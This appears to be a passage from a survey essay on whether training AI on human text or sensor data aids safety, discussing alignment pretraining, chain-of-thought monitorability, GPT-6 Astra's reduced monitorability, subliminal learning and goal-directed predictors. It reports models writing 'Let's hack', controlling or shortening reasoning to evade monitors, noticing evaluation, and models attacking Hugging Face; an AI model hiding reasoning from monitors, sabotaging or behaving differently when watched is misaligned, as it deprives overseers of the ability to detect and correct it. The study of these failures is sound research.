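The cleanest test of the claim would keep the prediction objective and change only the characters in the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. It compares four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained to predict about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers replaced documents about AI or about evil non-human minds, about 9% of the data, with other text. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% of extra documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

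Other language models wrote the extra documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. They based the documents on 2,671 test questions and wrote about 2,800 of each kind for every question. Each question described a situation and offered the AI a good action and a bad one that would serve a goal such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions and produced no documents for them.

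The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action when the prompt told it that it was an AI assistant.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained with the same objective, so the differences between them must come from the data, apart from chance variation between training runs. This strongly supports treating the claim as one about the content of the data. The good stories also improved answers to questions they had not been written for, so the model had not simply memorised what to choose.

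The bad stories had a much weaker effect. Because the researchers presented the two answers in both orders, a model whose choice didn't depend on their meaning would choose the bad action about 50% of the time. The model trained on bad stories chose it no more often than that, and on the held-out questions it chose it no more often than the ordinary model did. The experiment shows that good stories can give a model a strong preference for the good answer, but it doesn't show that bad stories made a model prefer the bad one.

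Removing documents about AI also helped less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these examples, the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI facing such choices has learned neither to consider the harmful action nor to reject it.

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, although bad stories added late in training did have a lasting effect.

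Good stories also worked well when added late in training. Adding them in a short extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many tokens, led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout training. The good stories reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Choosing between two written answers tests only what the model predicts an AI assistant would do in a single step, not in a long task with real tools, which these models were too weak to attempt. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, and they did not use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which developers now use widely. The good stories also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, so a character that does well in these tests can still turn bad after narrow training.

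More capable models might also recognise the stories as propaganda. One reply in the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire* is that, to do so, a model would have to understand its own situation while still learning from the stories, or remember them in detail later. By then it would probably have seen many other artificial documents and have no particular reason to distrust these. Nobody has tested this on a model capable enough for the worry to apply.

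### What disappears with the text

A model trained only on star brightness never learned to simulate a helpful professional, so developers can't bring out an Assistant like that by training it further. A few examples can have a large effect on a language model because they bring out a character whose other habits the model has already learned. Developers of a sensor system that takes actions would have to specify or reward each of those habits separately.

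Norms are missing as well, even when the data is about people. Suppose telemetry from trucks shows that 30% of drivers exceed the speed limit on a road. A good predictor will give speeding a probability of 0.3, and nothing in the readings marks it as wrong. Text about the same road would include complaints, fines, excuses and apologies, and a model can learn from these that people disapprove of speeding even where it is common.

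The star model would also have no villains to imitate. If a developer trained it further on false readings for one type of star, its forecasts for other types might become worse too, but it could not adopt the character of someone who gives false readings and wants to rule the world. Light curves contain no paperclip-making AI and nothing like the stories that Vetter and colleagues found behind the harmful features. Emergent misalignment in its usual form therefore seems to be a drawback of training on human text, though nobody appears to have looked for an equivalent in models trained without it.

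In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, whereas adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Training on sensor data removes both the bad examples and the good ones, so it gives up the larger benefit in this experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the filtered model still had plenty of human characters to learn from and a star model could not take the test at all.

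Training data without villains doesn't make a system safe once developers train it to act. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting parameters, without any human games. Whatever makes such a network play to win cannot be a persona. Marks and colleagues say their account might weaken if developers train AI assistants in very unfamiliar settings, such as those involving industrial sensors or genomic data. An agent of this kind would not turn into a character from a film, but people also could not predict its behaviour by asking what sort of person it resembled.

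### How human-like safe motives must be

Losing human characters matters most if an AI has to be human-like to be safe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI will acquire a complicated mix of strange drives that will lead to disaster. On the book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, they accept that human data helps, but not that it helps much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. This makes success enormously more likely, but the task is still hopeless.

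Their reason is that an AI has to care about the right things in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would repeat the same "best" day forever. They also argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could be acting nicely for many other reasons.

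Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, disputes this in a review of the book's argument. Like Pope, he thinks human text makes human-like motives more likely, because the model learns human concepts early in training. But his main objection is that safe motives need not be very human-like. He accepts that an AI that optimised the whole future for almost-right values would be disastrous. He would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

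Such a refusal applies to actions rather than outcomes. An AI that cares about the total number of lies might tell one now to prevent five later, but an AI that refuses to lie would not. Carlsmith argues that such a refusal can tolerate errors that a plan for the whole future cannot. For example, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but people still find them reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with strange motives could be safe if it rejected the dangerous options it actually encountered.

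Carlsmith concedes that the motives of current AI may well be alien, and that this makes it harder to predict how they will apply in new situations. An AI that pursues a long-term goal under a rule against lying might find a way to take control without lying. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange drives of AI that is smarter than people, but he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability whose options people can still restrict.

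The disagreement therefore depends on how capable the AI is and how many dangerous options it has. If a system has thousands of easy ways to take over, a rule that blocks most of them is little help, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case. If it has few, an imperfect refusal could be enough. Both positions give human characters less importance than the persona account does, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the characters help too little and Carlsmith thinks safety may be possible without them. Carlsmith's proposal still needs some human content, since an AI has to understand an instruction to follow it, and a star model cannot understand one.

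In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives human text far more weight, treating it as the only source of the lasting kindness in language models. His remark about promises of honesty can be turned into a thought experiment about an internet where the words "I'm gonna be honest" always come before a lie. A model trained on that internet would have the same objective as one trained on the real internet, and could predict its text just as well. But if developers then rewarded the model for promising to be honest, they would be selecting for lying.

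## Checking the claim that the model's reasoning can be read

The sixth claim is that people can check how a language model reaches an answer because the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, in human language. If so, they can look for signs of trouble in the chain of thought instead of having to guess which character the model is playing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought while misbehaving. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy researcher interviewed for Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026) said that investigators had few ways to work out what had happened other than reading the models' chains of thought.

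Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nevertheless call this opportunity "fragile" because it depends on how developers currently build and train their models.

### Why written reasoning is readable

The first condition for readable reasoning is that the model uses words roughly as people do. It learned from proofs, advice and arguments in which people explained their reasoning in shared words, and it tends to write its own reasoning the same way.

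The second condition is that hard tasks require the model to do some of its computation in the text. In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones as the network produces a token. A result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only if the network outputs it as a token and then takes that token as input. Suppose a calculation takes 450 sequential steps, and a network has 100 layers that can each do one step. The network needs at least five passes, so it has to output at least four tokens carrying intermediate results before it can finish.

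A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity and consider it a less robust basis for monitoring.

The first condition depends on the content of the training data, and the second on the network's architecture and the task. Nguyen and Fablet's model of ship movements is also a transformer, so a long enough calculation would have to pass through its outputs too. But those outputs are predicted positions, which leave no room for notes. If a developer added blank tokens as a scratch pad and rewarded accurate forecasts, the model might learn to use them, but nobody would know what the tokens meant.

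### Whether the text reflects what drove the answer

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A legible chain of thought can still omit the decisive step. A third property, faithfulness, is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

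Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. One is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the answer may not depend on the reasoning. The other is to add something to the question, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions its effect on the answer. Suppose a model answers "B" to a medical question 20% of the time, but 60% of the time when the question includes the patient's belief that the answer is B. The patient's opinion then accounts for about two-thirds of the "B" answers to the second version. If the reasoning for those answers discusses only symptoms, it omits something that often decided the answer.

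In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues conclude that a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but argue that they can still be useful for monitoring. A model can leave out a hint on an easy question because it can use the hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan complicated sabotage without writing out its reasoning. The tests available in 2025 are weak evidence about the dangerous cases, because they mostly used simple questions and did not distinguish whether a model needs to write out its reasoning from whether it tends to. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

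### How later training can weaken readability

During reinforcement learning, developers usually reward a model for its final answer, regardless of the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This helps monitoring, because training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look good. But the reward doesn't favour clear English either, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on results drifted away from it.

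If a developer penalises offensive or suspicious thoughts in a model's reasoning during training, the model may stop writing them but still act on them. Rewarding only the final answer can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning directly, because it might also make the reasoning safer.

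In March 2026, the evidence on one of these risks looked reassuring. OpenAI and university researchers tested whether models could control their chains of thought on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced the rate more than tenfold. OpenAI welcomed the results in its post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

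### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can work out particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in what the chain of thought reveals "substantial".

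OpenAI used tests that Guan and colleagues had published in 2025. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, tries to answer a question about what Astra did. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

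Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's chains were shorter and sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed among longer chains but persisted in two of the tests. In one, information about a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning appeared independent of that opinion.

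Astra could also control its reasoning much better than Sol. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found. So a reassuring result from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

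A model may be able to control its reasoning without tending to deceive. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can avoid detection comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but those given everything generally did worse.

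Evaluators can still learn something from the chain of thought that they can't learn from actions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found mentions of being under evaluation in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was aligned. Apollo had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to Sol's chains of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives ordinary customers only summaries of the reasoning.

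Further training may restore some readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Suppose an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain lets the observer tell which it is with 90% accuracy in both cases, the chain provides about 0.53 bits of information. A blank chain provides none. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. But reasoning can be informative about an output without having caused it, as when a model chooses an answer and then writes a justification.

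### Reasoning without words

If a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, a monitor has nothing to read. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues tested how well models answer without a chain of thought, using more than 30,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and strategy. They estimated how long a person would typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time under this condition. They report that this time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and that it has doubled roughly every year across frontier models.

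An earlier median forecast was that models' no-CoT time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra's probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. If the true figure is 30 minutes, it is ten times GPT-5.5's, an increase that would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate. The estimate is rough, ranging from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra answered nearly every question correctly on many of the benchmarks.

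Part of the explanation may be prediction training itself. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that finished models can do more without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is the number e raised to the average prediction loss, so a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of about 4, the same uncertainty as choosing between four equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues report the same link in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They expect scaling to make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

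This complicates the optimists' case. Learning to predict human text teaches a model to reason in words, but as the model gets better at prediction, it seems to need words for fewer tasks, even though it is still trained on human data and could still write readable reasoning.

Architecture can have the same effect. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If the 100-layer network described earlier ran 50 of its layers four times, it could do 250 steps in one pass instead of 100. The 450-step calculation would then need one intermediate token instead of four.

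Other designs let a model carry out a longer chain of reasoning in vectors, which are lists of numbers, without turning each step into a word. Vectors are attractive to developers because they can have thousands of entries, while a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. But there is no dictionary for looking up what a vector means. A model trained entirely on human writing could reason this way, so human data alone does not make reasoning readable.

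Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible, and critics worried mainly that other companies would go further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The architecture could still affect how much Astra can do without a chain of thought, and Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve this ability.

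### What people can inspect in a sensor model

Suppose the star-brightness model forecasts 0.998 for the next reading. An astronomer can compare the forecast with the actual reading, but cannot tell from the number whether the model detected a planet passing in front of the star, a dark spot on its surface or a quirk of the telescope. The model's intermediate steps are vectors whose entries have no agreed meaning. A language model's internal steps are vectors too, but when it writes down an intermediate result, it uses words that people can read.

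People could inspect a robot world model's rollout, which is the sequence of future states it predicts. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead of pixels, so they would first need a second network, called a decoder, to turn each representation into a picture. The picture can mislead by showing details the representation doesn't contain. If the representation records a cup but not whether it is full, a decoder trained to draw realistic scenes still has to draw the cup as full or empty.

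Even an accurate rollout shows only what the model predicts will happen, not why. If the arm stops short of the cup, the rollout doesn't show whether the model predicts a collision or was merely trained on many recordings that end there. A rollout can also miss anything outside the camera's view, as in the guarded vault example. But people can compare a rollout with what later happens, which they usually can't do with a written reason.

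Probes examine the network's internal activity directly, and the storm and orbit experiments showed that they can find familiar physical concepts there. But a researcher has to choose the concept first, so a probe for storms will detect only storms. Someone who reads "Let's hack" in a chain of thought may discover a problem that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal activity instead of Astra's text, and *Beyond Training* describes such methods as still at the research stage.

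### When a language model explains the driving

Developers can also attach a language model that explains a sensor system's output in words. The explanation may have no part in producing the output, even if it reads like the system's reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes an action generated through the text from one generated alongside it. Observing the two together can't prove that the text causes the action, so researchers have to change the text and see what happens to the action.

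Driving models provide the most direct tests. Many of them take camera images, write a sentence such as "Slow down for the pedestrian", then output a path for the car. In one of them, OmniDrive, the part that plans the path doesn't receive the written reasoning, so the text cannot influence the driving.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose designs allow the reasoning to influence the planned path. They kept the images the same, rewrote each model's reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far its planned path moved. To exclude the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

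The table covers the three models they tested on the same set of real driving scenes. The first two results columns, calculated from their measurements, show the movement as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matches stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
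| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

AutoVLA's text usually described the direction correctly, but deleting the text changed the path more than reversing the decision in it did. The cameras and other inputs may therefore determine both the text and the path. The two Alpamayo models responded more to a rewritten decision, but their stated direction matched their path only about half the time. Whether the text describes the path accurately therefore has to be tested separately from whether it influences the path.

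The low match for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to the test. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side where the path ended. A car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up on the left, and the Alpamayo examples in the paper are nudges of this kind.

The 19% figure is also relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is so drastic a change that even a small fraction of its effect can matter on the road. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by about two metres on average, beyond the effect of a paraphrase. The text therefore has some influence, but someone who relied on it to explain the driving would often be wrong.

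Alpamayo-1.5, which had received reinforcement learning, responded consistently to all three kinds of changed decision, while Alpamayo-R1, which had only supervised fine-tuning, responded strongly to only one. This comparison of two models doesn't establish that reinforcement learning strengthened the connection, but it also doesn't support the idea that such training always weakens it.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object given as the reason in a model's explanation. The new explanations never treated the object as still present, so they did depend on the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case, the direction stated in Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from right to left while its path stayed almost the same.

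Song and colleagues, whose work Manalu and colleagues discuss, found that driving models trained without written reasoning, or even without images, could still plan well, but that models trained without the background information supplied as text did worse. They proposed that the written reasoning is a by-product of planning and not a cause of it. Because the experiments compared differently trained models, they could not show whether a particular model used its own written reasoning.

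*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that reason better about a scene also plan better. It asked ten driving models and three general ones questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models' scores had no statistically detectable relationship with how well their planned paths adapted to the same imagined changes. This is weaker evidence than experiments that edit a model's own reasoning, because the comparison involves few models and language models helped construct the reference paths.

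These driving systems contain language models, so they have learned from human writing, and their explanations are in ordinary English that anyone can read. But the explanations aren't reliably connected to the path, and fluency alone doesn't make them so.

The same test applies to an explanation of a factory sensor model's forecast. Suppose the sensor model forecasts that a pump will fail, and a language model adds that increased vibration is a sign that the pump's bearing is wearing out. An engineer can replace the vibration readings with normal ones and run the forecast again. If the sensor model still predicts failure with the same confidence, the increased vibration was probably not the reason for its forecast, even if the bearing is wearing out.

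## Looking for agents in data without words

Data without words can still reflect people's goals. A ship's track reflects where the crew wanted to go, and a drone's telemetry reflects what its pilot was looking for. An order book, which is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell, reflects traders' attempts to make money. Such data doesn't describe these goals, but a model trained on it may predict better if it represents them.

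### How goals leave traces in measurements

Goals are easiest to notice when something gets in the way. If a harbour closes, some of the ships heading there will slow down, some will wait outside, and others will turn towards another port. A model can predict these changes if it has inferred the ships' destination, but not if it only extends each ship's current course. That is why inferring the destination lowered the loss in the earlier example of ships slowing down for port.

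By contrast, knowing people's aims would hardly improve a forecast of the next reading in a record of stars or storms. People do influence both records, by choosing which stars to observe and by warming the climate. But a planet dims its star at regular intervals whatever anyone wants, and a hurricane doesn't turn away from the coast to avoid weakening over land.

A developer could estimate how much goals matter by training one model on ship tracks alone and another on the same tracks plus each ship's true destination. The difference in loss is the information the destination adds to the track. A small difference could mean destinations don't matter, or that the first model has already inferred them. Comparing the models near the start of each voyage, when the track reveals little about the destination, would help distinguish these cases.

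### What chess models infer about players

The best evidence comes from games. Li and colleagues trained a network on randomly generated Othello games and found that it represented the board. Random moves have no purpose, so this result doesn't show whether a network would represent players. A follow-up study had poor results with a network trained on about 133,000 games between people.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human dataset was too small and trained networks on 16 million human chess games. The networks started from random parameters, were given no rules and learned only to predict the next character of records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Linear probes on the larger network, with 50 million parameters, identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on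 an untrained copy.

Other probes tested whether the network represented the players' skill. They distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained copy. Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so estimating skill helps prediction. Nearly all chess players want to win, so keeping track of different goals helps prediction less than it would with data about ships, where goals vary more.

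Karvonen then changed the network's internal activity along a direction associated with skill while it played against Stockfish, a chess program, set to its lowest level. From the normal starting position, increasing skill raised the network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but decreasing it cut the rate to 11.9%. When games began with 20 random moves, the network won 16.7% of them, and increasing skill raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled weak play, so the network continued as a weak player would.

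The network could therefore play better than it usually did from those positions. An evaluator who tests a predictor only on records of poor performers might underestimate what it can do.

### Playing better than the people in the data

A predictor can also outperform every person it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate chess networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks with the 1000 and 1300 limits reached a rating of about 1500. They received no reward for winning. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), language models of chess usually learn to match recorded moves rather than to win.

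The improvement came from how the researchers sampled the moves. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, while the others divide equally between six blunders. A network that samples from these probabilities plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the "temperature" makes likely moves even likelier, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5, the best move has a probability of

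0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.73.

When the sampling temperature is near zero, the network almost always plays the move it rates most probable. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which the players' individual mistakes cancel out. They prove that, in their simplified setting, a network that samples from the unchanged probabilities can't do better than the best player in its data.

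The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players made the same blunder, a network at low temperature would make it every time. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and its training data was less varied than the other two datasets.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a network can find solutions beyond human experts. But their result weakens the claim that imitation keeps a system within the human range, because a network may choose only moves that a person would play and still play a better game overall than any of those people could.

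### Predicting the actions that lead to success

Chess networks learn what players usually do, whereas *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a GPT-style network to predict what an agent does when it is going to succeed. Each record contained the situations an agent faced, its actions and its "return-to-go", the total reward it would still collect. To use the network, a person enters a high target return, and the network predicts an action to match. Software carries out the action, lowers the target by any reward received and runs the network again to predict the next action.

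This can produce purposeful behaviour from data that contains none. Suppose people wander at random through a maze and turn left half the time at a fork. Of those who turn left, 20% reach the exit, compared with 2% of those who turn right. So 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, of the successful walks go left. A network asked to continue a successful walk should therefore turn left 91% of the time, even though nobody in the data was looking for the exit. Chen and colleagues describe a similar example in which a network trained only on random walks finds the shortest path.

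The network was trained only to predict, but its training records included rewards, and the user set its goal by supplying a number. Records of star brightness contain no actions or rewards, so a user could not set a goal this way for a network trained on them.

Asking for a high return helps in some tasks but not others. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the network scored 267.5 in the video game Breakout, compared with 138.9 for the same design without the return. In Qbert it scored 15.4, compared with 17.3 without the return. In simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the network often performed about as well as one trained only on the best part of the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the central limitation as difficulty with "trajectory stitching", which means joining good parts of different records into a better whole.

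### Learning from records of learning

A network can also acquire a way of learning from the agents it is trained to predict. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement learning agents from the start of their training. They then trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from its earlier observations, actions and rewards. Because the agents kept improving, the transformer had to predict their improvement to predict their actions accurately.

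The researchers then let the transformer act in new tasks without changing its parameters. In one, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9-by-9 grid. There were 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and the training records covered fewer than 2,000. The transformer improved over repeated attempts until its performance was close to the best possible, mostly on combinations it had never seen.

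In a control experiment, a transformer trained only on expert behaviour, without the record of improvement, failed to explore and learn in most of the tasks. The successful transformer also needed an input long enough to hold about two to four attempts, so that the input showed progress from one attempt to the next.

This complicates two of the optimists' claims. Training never rewarded the transformer, but once connected to a task it acted to get more reward, because it was predicting systems that did. So a system trained only to predict may still seek reward in use. If the recorded agents had learned to exploit a faulty score, the transformer might have copied that too, although these experiments did not test it.

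*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method can require records from thousands of learning agents and that the ability to adapt can fade as training continues. *Vintix* (2025) replaces real learning records with ones that are easier to produce. These start with random actions and gradually switch to a skilled demonstrator's, so that they look like learning. Ordinary telemetry could conceivably contain similar records, such as a new pilot's first hundred flights.

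### Road users and norms without words

Driving records reflect both individual drivers' goals and the rules they share. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a model that divides movement into tokens and predicts the next one for every road user in a scene. The researchers trained it from scratch on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and larger versions predicted better when they had enough data. This improvement doesn't establish that the model represents where drivers want to go, since speed and road layout may be enough to predict the next few seconds.

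Data without words could still carry norms, because norms can appear as regular patterns in what people do. Drivers keep to their lanes, stop at red lights and let others go first at junctions, so a model that predicts driving well has to predict this behavior. If its output steers a car, the car will usually do the same.

But the model learns the pattern without the reason. Drivers may give way out of courtesy, fear of a crash or fear of a fine, and their tracks can look identical. If the reason matters in a new situation, such as an empty road with no police, the data may not determine what the model will do. The model also learns common violations. In the earlier example, 30% of truck drivers were speeding. At a temperature near zero, a model choosing between "speeding" and "not speeding" would never speed on that road, but it would always speed if 60% of drivers had been speeding.

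Battlefield data could contain much less welcome patterns. A model of drone flights may predict better if it recognises pursuit, and a model of vehicle movements may need to predict hiding and the use of decoys. Suppose crews drive an empty truck along an exposed road whenever a real convoy leaves by another route. A model could learn to predict the two movements together without any concept of a lie. If it controlled the trucks, it could mislead an observer just as the crews did. This is an inference from how prediction works, not an experimental result, but it means that data without any written villains could still contain deceptive conduct.

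### Does the behaviour carry over?

Some of the learned behaviour carries over to situations outside the training data, at least on similar tasks. Karvonen checked 100 of the chess network's games and found that every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. Laskin and colleagues also tested their method on a choice between ten slot machines. The better machines were usually the odd-numbered ones in training and the even-numbered ones in the test, but the transformer still learned to choose well, nearly matching the algorithm it had copied.

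These results cover new positions in a familiar game and new goals in a familiar kind of task, so they aren't evidence that a model trained on aggressive driving would make aggressive trades. Emergent misalignment in language models does spread to unrelated subjects. Unlike driving logs, which show drivers only on the road, text describes the same sort of character in many settings.

Even small changes can cause problems once a model's own actions determine what it sees next. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without one, and an early error can lead it into situations missing from the training data. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes this problem in robot air hockey. The researchers trained student networks on 20,000 games played by a teacher network, then let the students play and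 recorded what the teacher would have done in the situations they reached. Training on these corrections makes unfamiliar situations less of a problem, but the teacher must still be available.

### When a simulated agent becomes a real one

When someone connects the earlier ship-track model to an autopilot, the predictor becomes a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. If the model predicts that a smuggler would turn towards a quiet beach, the autopilot turns the ship towards it.

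Bereska and Gavves write that a language model can simulate an agent, or developers can turn the model into one through reinforcement learning. A simulated agent connected to an actuator, a device that carries out commands, can act in the physical world without that training. On the simulator account, the model itself may have no goals, but a simulated agent steering the ship could still endanger anyone in the ship's path.

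The code connecting prediction to action can be short. In Decision Transformer, one line gets an action from the network and the next carries it out. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026) adapts Wayformer, a model that forecasts road users' movements, to control vehicles in a traffic simulation. The adapted model predicts a series of controls, but the simulator executes only the first before the model predicts again. These frequent updates let the model respond to unexpected events, but they don't change whose behaviour it predicts.

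Once the model is connected, the record it continues also includes its own past actions. The chess result suggests that if a few errors make the record look like a poor driver's, the model may continue as a poor driver would. A developer should therefore test it from bad starting positions as well as ordinary ones.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Checking a dataset for people is not enough if AI systems wrote part of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

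1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

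*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. A student with the same starting parameters can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, and this makes it favour cats too. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared.

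The same shift has different side effects in a different model, which explains why the numbers usually pass on a trait only between models with a shared base. Blank and colleagues found that the directions for such traits in Olmo 3 made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions one report of transfer between models of different designs, but through ordinary language instead of numbers. In its own experiments, a trait could persist, though it slowly weakened, down a chain of models each trained on the previous one's output.

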